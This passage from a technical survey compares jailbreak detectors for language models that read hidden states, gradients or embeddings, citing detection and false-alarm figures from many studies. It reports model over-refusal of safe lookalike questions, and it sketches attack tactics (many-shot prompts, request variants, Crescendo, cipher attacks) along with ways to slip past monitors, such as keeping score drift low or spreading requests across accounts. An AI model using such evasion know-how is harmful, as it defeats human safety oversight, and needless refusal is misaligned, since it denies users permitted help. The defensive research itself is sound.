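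- Many examples: a "many-shot" prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The model then tends to continue the pattern.
- Many requests: the attacker sends variants of one request until one works. If a detector missed each variant with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, at least one of 20 variants would get past it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The detector would also raise about 19 alarms, but these help only if the operator connects them.

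### Ways to score a conversation

Let s(t) be the score of the user's message at turn t, read on its own, and h(t) the last-token state after the model has read the whole conversation up to that message. A detector can use them in several ways:

- Latest turn: use s(t) and ignore everything earlier.
- Whole history: compute the score from h(t). A compromise is to score a window containing only the last few messages.
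- Maximum: flag the conversation if any message so far has exceeded the threshold.
- Running sum: C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + s(t) − a), where a is a typical harmless score. Repeated small excesses add up, and low scores bring the sum back down.
- Path: measure how far the score or the hidden state has moved since the first turn, for example s(t) − s(1) or ‖h(t) − h(1)‖. *TrajGuard* follows a similar path from token to token within one answer.

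A detector inside the guarded model gets h(t) without extra computation, because the model already processes the conversation history to answer. Scoring the latest message alone takes a separate pass through the model.

The operator has to set the threshold using complete harmless conversations, whichever score they choose. If each harmless message had an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, the maximum rule would flag 9.6 per cent of harmless ten-message conversations.

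### A five-turn example

In this invented example, the alarm threshold for a single message is 5 and the typical harmless score, a, is 2. The attack moves steadily towards a dangerous request. The harmless conversation has the same five scores in a different order.

| Turn | Attack: score | Attack: running sum | Attack: drift | Harmless: score | Harmless: running sum | Harmless: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
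| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | −1.0 |

No message reaches 5, and both conversations have the same maximum and average. The running sums end fairly close together, at 5.8 and 4.8, but drift separates the conversations clearly. With a drift threshold of 2.5, the alarm comes at turn 4, before the final request.

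Drift can also rise in a harmless conversation, such as one that starts with a greeting and moves on to a toxicology assignment. An attacker can keep the drift small by opening with a harmless question that sounds suspicious. The running sum is better at detecting a steady signal. Five messages that each score 3.5 have no drift, but their running sum reaches 7.5. The dialogue studies below compare single messages, windows and whole histories, but none tests a simple drift score like this one.

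### Learning a gradual attack from a few examples

The contrastive detectors that Hua and colleagues built missed most gradual attacks until the training data included a few. The researchers added as many as 50 of these conversations from the SafeMTData collection to the training data and tested on a fixed set of 100 others, with five runs for each setting. Five to ten examples were enough for both KCD and MCD, on both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and the detectors remained reliable on the original test prompts.

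KCD's learned projection is a more likely cause of its improvement than the stored examples. The examples alone can hardly explain it, because KCD by default measures the distance to the 50th-nearest harmful reference, and ten new conversations can fill at most ten of those 50 places. The projection's training groups prompts by dataset, so even a few examples may teach it to recognise the style of SafeMTData. A test on harmless conversations written in the same style would show whether it had learned anything about harm.

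Hua and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why five examples suffice. They argue that if a new kind of attack varies in only r directions, the number of examples needed for an accurate score grows in proportion to (r + 1)/ε², where ε is the permitted error. But their proof is only a sketch, and in it the estimated mean has an error of about √(256/n), up to a constant, for n examples with 256 coordinates. For five examples this error is about 7, while ε has to be below 1. The final formula omits the 256, so the explanation is not convincing.

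### Adding the history to a prototype detector

JDPI, a detector that Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe, shows what a longer context can add. It uses a separate sentence encoder instead of the guarded model's hidden states. Qiu and Li fine-tune the encoder to move harmful and harmless texts apart, then divide each group into clusters and store the cluster centres, which they call prototypes. JDPI measures the distance d₁ from a new text to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance d₀ to the nearest harmless one:

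score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d₀ − d₁)/T))

T controls how sharply the score changes. With d₀ = 0.6, d₁ = 0.4 and T = 0.1, the score is 0.88.

The test used 896 conversations from a dataset whose attacks replace words using a cipher and spread the instructions across several messages. About a fifth of the conversations were completely harmless, and nearly as many were lookalikes that used harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose. JDPI flagged a conversation if its score exceeded the threshold at any turn.

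| | Latest message only | All user messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| False alarms, all harmless conversations | 51.2% | 22.0% |
| False alarms, completely harmless | 28.6% | 0% |
| False alarms, lookalikes | 75.0% | 45.0% |

The history makes a large difference here, probably because one message from a cipher attack is hard to interpret without the others. Even so, JDPI flagged nearly half of the lookalikes.

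These figures come from the last of six saved versions of the encoder. The first version flagged every conversation, with or without the history. In each of the other five, the history reduced the false alarm rate to between 18 and 38 per cent. It reduced the rate of missed attacks in three of those five and increased it by two or three percentage points in the other two. The evidence that the history reduces false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves detection.

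Part of the problem was that Qiu and Li set the threshold on complete prompts, each containing the full request, and then applied it to unfinished conversations. A linear classifier using the same encoder had a false-alarm rate of 10.7 per cent on complete prompts, but it flagged every conversation in the turn-by-turn test.

### When more history makes detection worse

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about conversation history on one model. They tested GradSafe, which uses gradients instead of hidden states. A gradient describes how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the probability of a given answer. GradSafe computes the gradient for a prompt followed by "Sure" and measures its cosine similarity to the average gradient for known harmful prompts.

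The researchers compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with 2,000 length-matched conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. They also ran Crescendo against Llama 3.1 and kept the 149 attacks that succeeded. GradSafe received only the user's messages. When a conversation was scored in windows, its score was that of the highest-scoring window. The table gives the AUROC.

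| Text scored at once | Llama 3.1, human attacks | Llama 3.1, Crescendo | Qwen2.5, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Two messages | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| Three messages | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven messages | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All messages | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, GradSafe worked best against human attacks when it scored single messages. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it caught 51 per cent of the attacks this way, compared with 32 per cent when it scored all messages together. Scoring single messages also worked better in conversations with seven or more user turns, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.741. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since harmless messages add gradients that point in other directions. On Qwen, scoring all messages together worked slightly better, so dilution cannot be a general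 rule, although all the Qwen results were close to chance.

Whether earlier messages help detection probably depends on whether the evidence is in one message or spread over several. Many of the human-written attacks contain at least one suspicious message, which a short window isolates, whereas JDPI's cipher attacks spread their meaning over several messages.

Crescendo is harder to detect because its user messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content appears mainly in the model's answers. GradSafe scored Crescendo attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. A hidden-state detector that reads the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, might catch the attack one turn later, because Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal can return while a model is answering. GradSafe's results cannot confirm that it would.

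The choice of harmless conversations affected the results as much as the choice of window. The three-message window had an AUROC of 0.984 against 183 tidy conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threshold that worked best in that test flagged 8.7 per cent of those conversations but 90.9 per cent of the WildChat ones.

### Learning which turns matter

A classifier trained on whole conversations can learn how to combine the turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier built at the security company Zscaler. An encoder first turns each message or answer into a vector. A small attention network then reads these vectors in order, along with the speaker's role, and can look back at individual words. The researchers trained the system on 98,626 labelled conversations.

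On 14,038 other conversations, it detected 92.1 per cent of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent. When the researchers replaced the attention network with an average of the turn vectors, detection fell to 75.6 per cent and false alarms rose to 4.6 per cent. An average gives every turn the same weight and ignores their order. Distance detectors that average hidden states over a conversation would have the same weakness, but the result suggests that combining turns better could help them.

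Hu and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak if any answer contained harmful content, and they hid only the final answer from the classifier. Its input could therefore often include harmful text that the model had already produced, which a detector acting before the first harmful answer would not have. The training and test data also shared several sources and attack strategies, although the researchers removed duplicate conversations.

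### Many-shot prompts

None of the distance detectors described so far has a separate detection rate for many-shot prompts, so their performance on this attack is largely unknown. *HSF* (2024) provides the closest result, for a filter based on hidden states. One of its six test attacks, ICA, places a few examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the real request. When the hidden states of Llama-2-7B were reduced to two principal components, simple boundaries could separate harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but the result covers all six attacks together, and a few examples may affect the model much less than hundreds would.

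A many-shot prompt could affect distance scores in conflicting ways. Its examples contain a lot of harmful text, which should bring the hidden state closer to harmful references. They also make the model more likely to comply, which could weaken the refusal signal that HiddenDetect uses. A one-class detector might flag the prompt just for being long and repetitive, but it would probably also flag harmless prompts that use many examples to teach the model a task, such as sorting customer reviews.

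Long prompts can also hide a small amount of harmful text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested whether three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could list the hateful, offensive or toxic sentences mixed in with harmless ones. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. They generally did better when those sentences came at the beginning and when the harm was explicit. The paper tested the models' answers, and a hidden state may contain information that the model fails to use. But the result fits the earlier calculation, in which a fixed number of harmful tokens gets a smaller share of attention as the prompt grows.

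### Testing a batch of requests

An operator can also look for attacks in a batch of traffic by using a two-sample test. The test compares the hidden states of recent requests with those of harmless reference prompts to check whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

Suppose the hidden states have one useful coordinate, with a spread of 1 among harmless prompts, and attacks lie 2 units higher on average with the same spread. A detector that scores one prompt at a time would catch about 37 per cent of the attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. In a batch of n prompts with a share π of attacks, the average moves up by 2π, while chance typically moves it by 1/√n. The shift therefore amounts to

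z = 2π√n

standard errors, assuming a very large reference set. To reach z = 3, the operator needs 900 prompts if one in 20 is an attack, 22,500 if one in 100 is, and 2.25 million if one in 1,000 is. Pooling can reveal attacks that are hard to catch individually, but the batch has to grow with the square of the dilution.

The operator does not know which coordinate to examine. If a hidden state had 4,096 independent coordinates, about 11 of them would differ by more than three standard errors by chance. A standard remedy is to pool the two sets, split them at random many times and see how large a difference the same search finds each time. The original difference counts as evidence only if it is larger than nearly all of these.

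*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies a calibrated test of this kind to hidden states. The test needs only attack-free reference data and searches for the features that best distinguish the new batch. On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped in a larger structure, and the two groups lay in almost perpendicular directions.

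The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so the features partly reflect how a prompt is built. A sudden rise in harmless role-play, or any other change in what users ask for, could therefore trigger an alarm. The alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify the prompts responsible, but an operator could use the discovered features to decide which prompts to inspect first.

Qian and colleagues' monitors also pool evidence over many requests, but their test streams contained only attacks, so no harmless traffic diluted the evidence. When the researchers limited the cumulative monitor to the last ten prompts, its detection rate for new attack methods fell from 64.8 to 37.7 per cent.

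Grouping requests by account can reduce the dilution. In the example above, if half the messages from one account were attacks, nine messages would be enough to reach three standard errors. An attacker could respond by spreading the requests over many accounts.

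## False alarms on harmless but unusual prompts

Harmless prompts trigger false alarms for two reasons. Some share words with harmful requests, as when a programmer asks how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a program. Others have little in common with anything in the reference set, such as radiology questions, source code, messages in Zulu, chapters of fiction and tables pasted without line breaks.

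Contrastive detectors tend to flag lookalikes, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, while one-class detectors tend to flag unfamiliar prompts. In the invented example below, a hidden state has three coordinates: how much the wording resembles that of harmful requests, how harmful the user's purpose is, and how odd the format is. The stored harmless prompts lie at (0, 0, 0) and the harmful ones at (4, 2, 0). The one-class score is the distance to the harmless prompts, and the contrastive score is that distance minus the distance to the harmful prompts. For the last column, the operator has also stored a lookalike at (4, 0, 0) as a harmless reference.

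| Prompt | Position | One-class score | Contrastive score | Contrastive score with stored lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Lookalike | (4, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Unfamiliar harmless prompt | (0, 0, 10) | 10.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Plain harmful request | (4, 2, 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Disguised harmful request | (3, 1, 0) | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

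The one-class detector gives the unfamiliar prompt the highest score because it measures how unusual a prompt is, not how harmful. With a threshold of 1, the contrastive detector allows that prompt, which is about equally far from both groups, but flags the lookalike. Storing the lookalike as a harmless example removes this false alarm, but it also lowers the scores of both harmful requests, and the detector now misses the disguised one. The operator could lower the threshold to catch it, but the detector would then be more likely to flag other harmless prompts.

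These are only tendencies. LatentBiopsy, for example, is a one-class detector, yet it separated AdvBench requests perfectly from XSTest lookalikes.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Most tests with harmless prompts that look harmful use one of two public benchmarks. One is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or violent verbs with a harmless target, such as gutting a fish. Others ask about video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The benchmark also has 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process".

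The benchmark was originally built to test chat models. In 2023, Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the safe questions outright with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 14 per cent without it. With the prompt, it refused 24 of the 25 questions that place violent words in a safe context, such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. A detector that reads the hidden states of such a model may make the same mistakes. Because the system prompt can change how the model treats a question, an operator should calibrate the detector with the same system prompt the live service uses.

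By 2024, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that look harmful. A language model wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five milder prompts. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. This produced about 80,000 lookalikes, such as a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The benchmark also contains about 1,000 harder lookalikes that several leading models refused, and 600 toxic prompts.

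OR-Bench's automatic labels contain some errors. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts are toxic, and the voting models pass 16 per cent of the toxic prompts and 96 per cent of the safe ones, then 16 of the 880 prompts that pass are toxic. A perfect detector would therefore flag about 1.8 per cent of these "harmless" prompts, so small differences between good detectors on this benchmark mean little.

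Cui and colleagues tested 32 chat models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless prompts that look toxic, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Many of the jailbreak defences they tested also made models refuse more of these harmless prompts.

### Eight detectors on the same lookalikes

Zhang and colleagues compared MTK with seven other detectors on OR-Bench. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of ordinary instructions from Dolly, then tested it on 500 lookalikes and 500 GCG jailbreaks. They also repeated the test after adding lookalikes, labelled as harmless, to the training data of the other seven detectors.

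| Detector | What it uses | Lookalikes flagged | Jailbreaks detected | Lookalikes flagged, after adding | Jailbreaks detected, after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | Verdict of a second language model | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| HSF | Trained classifier on hidden states | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | Gradients | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 9% | 71% | 8% | 67% |
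| HiddenDetect | Similarity to refusal words | 6% | 83% | 4% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes in the answer when the prompt changes slightly | 4% | 95% | 2% | 81% |
| SaP | Flat-sided "safe" region of hidden states | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| MTK | Neighbour ranks | 2% | 95% | – | – |

Four of the eight detectors flagged harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones more than twice as often as ordinary prompts. SmoothLLM, SaP and MTK flagged them less often. SelfDefend did worst, and it doesn't use hidden states, so the problem is not specific to detectors that do.

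Adding lookalikes to the training data reduced false alarms for all seven detectors but lowered detection for six of them. SaP's detection fell the most, by 32 percentage points, while its false alarms fell by two points. As in the invented example, a detector that learns to accept dangerous-sounding words has less evidence against a disguised request that contains them. Only SelfDefend lost no detection, and its false alarms fell by half.

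MTK's 2 per cent false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks, because a quarter of its harmless references were OR-Bench lookalikes. It is fairer to compare MTK with the other detectors after they had received lookalikes too. MTK still has the best combination of detection and false-alarm rates, although SelfDefend has a higher detection rate, SmoothLLM matches MTK's false-alarm rate, and SaP's is lower. The comparison does not include MTK without its stored lookalikes, or with lookalikes from a different benchmark, so it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that MTK separates intent from surface form.

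A similar test with pictures has the same weakness, because 50 of MTK's 300 harmless references came from the benchmark that supplied the test lookalikes. MTK flagged 1.4 per cent of these harmless lookalikes on LLaVA and 7.3 per cent on Qwen-VL, while six other detectors flagged between 12 and 45 per cent.

### Medical images and other new sources

JailDAM gives the clearest example of a one-class detector failing on unfamiliar prompts. Hua and colleagues trained its autoencoder on four-fifths of MM-Vet, then tested it on the remaining fifth and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. They then added harmless prompts from two sources not used in training, VQA-RAD (questions about medical images) and Alpaca (text-only instructions).

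| Harmless test prompts | AUROC | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 0.95 | 98% |
| MM-Vet, VQA-RAD and Alpaca | 0.706 | 0.57 | 95% |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but more than four in ten of its alarms were now false. The average rebuilding error was 0.099 for the familiar harmless prompts, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the harmless questions about medical images, which therefore looked slightly more suspicious on average than the attacks. The Alpaca instructions had lower errors, so most of the extra false alarms probably came from the medical questions.

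The fall in precision overstates how much worse the detector performed, because the second test also had a larger share of harmless prompts. With the same error rates, a tenfold increase in harmless prompts would have lowered precision from 0.95 to about 0.65. AUROC does not depend on that share, so its fall from 0.913 to 0.706 shows that the new prompts were harder to separate from attacks.

JailDAM uses CLIP embeddings, but FreqMask-KM, which reads hidden states, also did poorly on harmless collections missing from its reference set.

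Contrastive detectors can raise far fewer false alarms on such prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested MLPM on 6,982 harmless prompts from seven collections. The table shows its false-alarm rates on three versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters: the chat model, the base model without safety training, and a version that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning.

| Harmless prompts | Chat model | Base model | DeepSeek version |
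|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 3.9% | 14.0% | 4.6% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Programming tasks | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exam questions in 30 subjects | 0% | 9.4% | 51.3% |
| Opening messages of conversations | 0% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 1.8% | 8.2% | 2.7% |

On the chat model, code and mathematics caused no false alarms, and everyday instructions caused the most. This fits the invented example, in which being far from both groups does not make a prompt suspicious. Most of the other chat models in the study gave similar results, with an average false alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

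Such averages can be misleading, as the results for the DeepSeek version show. MLPM flagged half of the exam questions on this model but hardly any other prompts, a failure the researchers do not discuss. The false-alarm rate is 8.5 per cent when averaged over the seven collections but about 21 per cent over all prompts, because the exam questions form the largest collection. An operator who changes or retrains the guarded model should therefore repeat the false-alarm tests, even if the new version has the same architecture.

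### Users whose false-alarm rates are unknown

None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for speakers of particular dialects, users of low-resource languages (those with little training text), security researchers or medical professionals. The closest is the JailDAM test's use of medical images, which covers one kind of question and one detector. XSTest consists of single English sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on harmful requests in Zulu but had no matching set of harmless Zulu prompts, so a detector that flagged everything in Zulu would have done just as well on that attack.

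MLPM's 164 programming tasks do not test for false alarms on security researchers' prompts. Someone who pastes in malicious code and asks how it works may have written a prompt that resembles a harmful one and is also unlike those the detector was trained on. The same could be true of a doctor's question about lethal doses. Zhang and colleagues expect that reducing false alarms would especially help people with medical, legal and harm-reduction questions, but they did not measure the effect on these groups. They also warn that sarcasm and role-play may still cause false alarms.

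A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose 2 per cent of a service's harmless prompts come from security researchers, and the detector flags 40 per cent of these but only 0.2 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1 per cent. Calibration on a random sample of harmless traffic would not reveal this, and a sample of 200 prompts would contain only about four from the researchers. An operator would have to collect prompts from each group and measure each group's rate separately.

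### Wider reference sets

The most direct remedy is to store more kinds of harmless prompt. MLPM provides encouraging evidence that this works for lookalikes. It was trained on WildGuardMix, which includes both plain harmless prompts and harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report an F1 of 97.44 on XSTest for the Llama chat model, which is only possible if MLPM caught 190 of the 197 harmful prompts and flagged 3 of the 249 harmless ones. A contrastive detector can handle this kind of lookalike, then, without missing many harmful prompts. This is stronger evidence than MTK's result on OR-Bench because MLPM did not train on XSTest.

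FreqMask-KM recovered after rescaling with a few labelled texts, which suggests that a few new examples may be enough to fix false alarms on unfamiliar prompts. But someone has to know which kinds of prompt are missing from the existing examples.

How well this remedy works also depends on the type of score. A single Gaussian can become less sensitive as the added prompts widen its spread, whereas nearest-neighbour scores change only for prompts close to the new examples. Those prompts can include attacks, such as the disguised request in the invented example. An operator who adds lookalikes should therefore remeasure both detection and false alarms.

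### Contrastive scoring

When Hua and colleagues made JailDAM contrastive by adding a second autoencoder, its detection rate on their mixed test of text and pictures rose from 71 to 93 per cent. The false-alarm rate fell only from 27.1 to 24.4 per cent, so at the chosen thresholds nearly all the improvement was in catching more attacks. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms further but caught fewer attacks.

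The mixed test contained no medical images, so it does not show that contrastive scoring fixes the failure on them. Its 1,000 harmless prompts included 250 lookalikes from XSTest, which resemble harmful prompts, and 450 questions about photographs from a collection not used in training. KCD and MCD also raised many false alarms on these prompts, but the researchers did not report separate rates for each source, so it is unclear whether lookalikes or unfamiliar prompts caused more of them.

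### A second check instead of a refusal

A false alarm does less damage if it triggers a closer look or a more cautious answer instead of a refusal. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested two milder responses: adding a safety prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content, and steering the model by changing its hidden states while it answers. They applied each response either to every prompt or only to prompts that MLPM flagged, and compared the results with refusing flagged prompts.

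| Response | Llama 3, harmful prompts answered harmfully | Llama 3, harmless prompts refused | Mistral, harmful prompts answered harmfully | Mistral, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 36% | 2.5% | 78% | 1.9% |
| Refuse flagged prompts | 16% | 5.9% | 16% | 6.2% |
| Safety prompt, always | 25% | 6.0% | 54% | 3.5% |
| Safety prompt, flagged prompts only | 27% | 4.0% | 55% | 2.4% |
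| Steering, always | 36% | 53.8% | 40% | 18.7% |
| Steering, flagged prompts only | 45% | 4.7% | 46% | 3.6% |

Limiting the safety prompt to flagged prompts reduced false refusals by one or two percentage points and let through slightly more harmful answers. Limiting steering to flagged prompts reduced false refusals much more, but on Llama 3 it led to more harmful answers than no added defence. Refusing flagged prompts stopped far more attacks than either of these milder responses, but caused about four additional refusals per 100 harmless prompts. The milder responses therefore suit services where a wrongful refusal is a serious problem and the model already resists most attacks on its own.

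An operator can also send flagged prompts to a language model to judge. The judge in *TrajGuard* prevented most of the false alarms that the distance score alone would have caused on Vicuna. But a judge can also mistake harmless lookalikes for harmful prompts, as SelfDefend did. The judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the detector, so an operator should test it on the detector's false alarms.

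Zhang and colleagues recommend regular updates to the reference set and human review instead of silent blocking, but they test neither. Human review would be expensive on a large service. Reviewing 10,000 false alarms a day at two minutes each would take about 333 hours of work per day, and users would have to wait for their answers.

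## Re-tests on new datasets and real user traffic

Many of the benchmark tests above can't show whether a detector recognises harm or only which collection a prompt came from. Researchers have checked this by testing detectors on prompts from other collections and from real chatbot users. Much of this work uses linear probes, but it is also relevant to distance detectors because some Mahalanobis detectors are linear probes.

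### Instruction style and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-token states of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was about 99 per cent when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. The researchers then trained probes on harmless Alpaca instructions and harmful BeaverTails prompts, and tested them on three other collections.

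| Model | False alarms on Dolly | HarmBench detected | AdvBench detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 30% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 31% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12% | 21% | 36% |

On three of the models, the probe flagged harmful HarmBench requests less often than harmless Dolly instructions, so a badly placed threshold is probably not the only cause. Probes trained on a different harmful dataset caught at most 15 per cent of the harmful requests. Using larger models or hidden states from the middle layer did not consistently improve the results.

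To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless but keep their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites to change their sentence pattern as well, the probes flagged 17 per cent or less. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the style of the instruction. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe questions.

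A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100 per cent accurate when training and test prompts came from the same collections. High accuracy on such a test therefore can't show whether a probe detects harm or only particular wording.

The training data are a simpler explanation for these results than a flaw in probing itself, which Wang and colleagues blame. When style and harm always occur together in training, a probe can fit the data without separating them. The language models could make the distinction, since three of them classified at least 96 per cent of the prompts in each collection correctly when asked directly whether a prompt was safe. MLPM, which was also trained on harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, raised few false alarms on XSTest.

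Distance detectors have the same problem if the harmful and harmless prompts in their reference sets also differ in style. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the harmless rewrites lay among the harmful prompts, so a detector that measures distance along those directions would probably flag the rewrites too.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

Many harmful prompts in the standard collections are nearly copies of each other. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the sentence embeddings of every pair of prompts. More than 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to another request. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent were unique, compared with 94 per cent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16 per cent duplicates at the same threshold.

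Both collections also repeat phrases that make bad intentions obvious, such as "without getting caught". People who want to get past a safeguard have little reason to write this way.

Splitting AdvBench at random leaves many test prompts with a near-copy in the detector's reference set, which makes detection look better than it is. The repetition also makes the results less certain. Golchin and Wetter had 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests left after removing duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.9. If those 207 carry all the independent information, the margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be for 520 independent prompts.

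Golchin and Wetter removed the overt wording from harmful requests but kept the harmful aim. Ten chat models answered most of the rewritten requests, although they had refused nearly all the originals. They did not test hidden-state detectors. A detector that has learned the wording of the original datasets would probably miss many of the rewritten requests, but one that relies on the model's harmfulness signal might not.

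### Holding out whole datasets

A stricter test is to withhold an entire collection of prompts from training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 17 collections containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. The classifier was a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the user's message.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when every collection appeared in both training and testing, but fell to 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. The drop was similar on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.999 to 0.920. It was larger on two small Qwen models, from 0.998 to 0.845 on one and 0.829 on the other.

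Fomin also tested a Mahalanobis detector that compares a prompt with one harmless and one harmful mean, much like a single layer of MLPM. The table gives the accuracy of both methods on selected held-out collections. Accuracy is the detection rate on attack-only collections and the share of prompts correctly allowed on harmless ones.

| Held-out collection | Contents | Linear probe | Mahalanobis |
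|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 91% | 94% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 43% | 38% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 79% | 78% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79% | 84% |
| BIPIA | Mostly instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63% | 32% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71% | 34% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% | 99.9% |
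| Enron | Harmless business emails | 83% | 93% |
| **All 17, weighted by size** | | 82% | 76% |

The overall figures understate the Mahalanobis detector's performance because the two methods had different false-alarm rates. Across the five harmless collections, the Mahalanobis detector flagged about 3 per cent of prompts and the probe about 7 per cent. When the probe's threshold was raised to bring its false-alarm rate down to 3 per cent, it caught 64 per cent of plain harmful requests and 54 per cent of password attempts, compared with 70 and 84 per cent for the Mahalanobis detector. The probe was still far better on BIPIA and LLMail, where it caught about 60 per cent of attacks and the Mahalanobis detector caught 33 per cent.

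A good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another. Detection rates on AdvBench and HarmBench differed by about 50 percentage points, even though both contain harmful requests. The best token to read the hidden state from also varied between datasets. Reading it just before the answer, instead of at the end of the user's message, raised detection on HarmBench from 43 to 65 per cent but lowered it on LLMail from 71 to 29 per cent.

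Six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can label prompts from these collections correctly just by recognising which collection they came from. A classifier trained to name the collection from hidden states was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none changed overall accuracy by more than 2 points. One remedy removed the 16 directions that best identified the collections. This raised detection by 21 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent, another set of injections. Some of the removed directions apparently also help to identify attacks.

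David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by changing the input. They appended a short instruction telling the model to classify the user's message, and they read the hidden state after that instruction. On held-out collections, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1, by 3.2 for Gemma 4 and by 0.6 for Qwen 3.5. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", although the real labels helped more at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The instruction improves the ranking of prompts but does not set the threshold for flagging them, and they tested it only with trained probes.

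According to *Before the Last Token*, last-token probes that detected most plain harmful prompts missed many jailbreaks. Signs of harm often appeared at earlier tokens, but flagging a prompt for its highest-scoring token caused too many false alarms. A model of how the hidden states changed over the prompt caught many of the missed jailbreaks without so many false alarms.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

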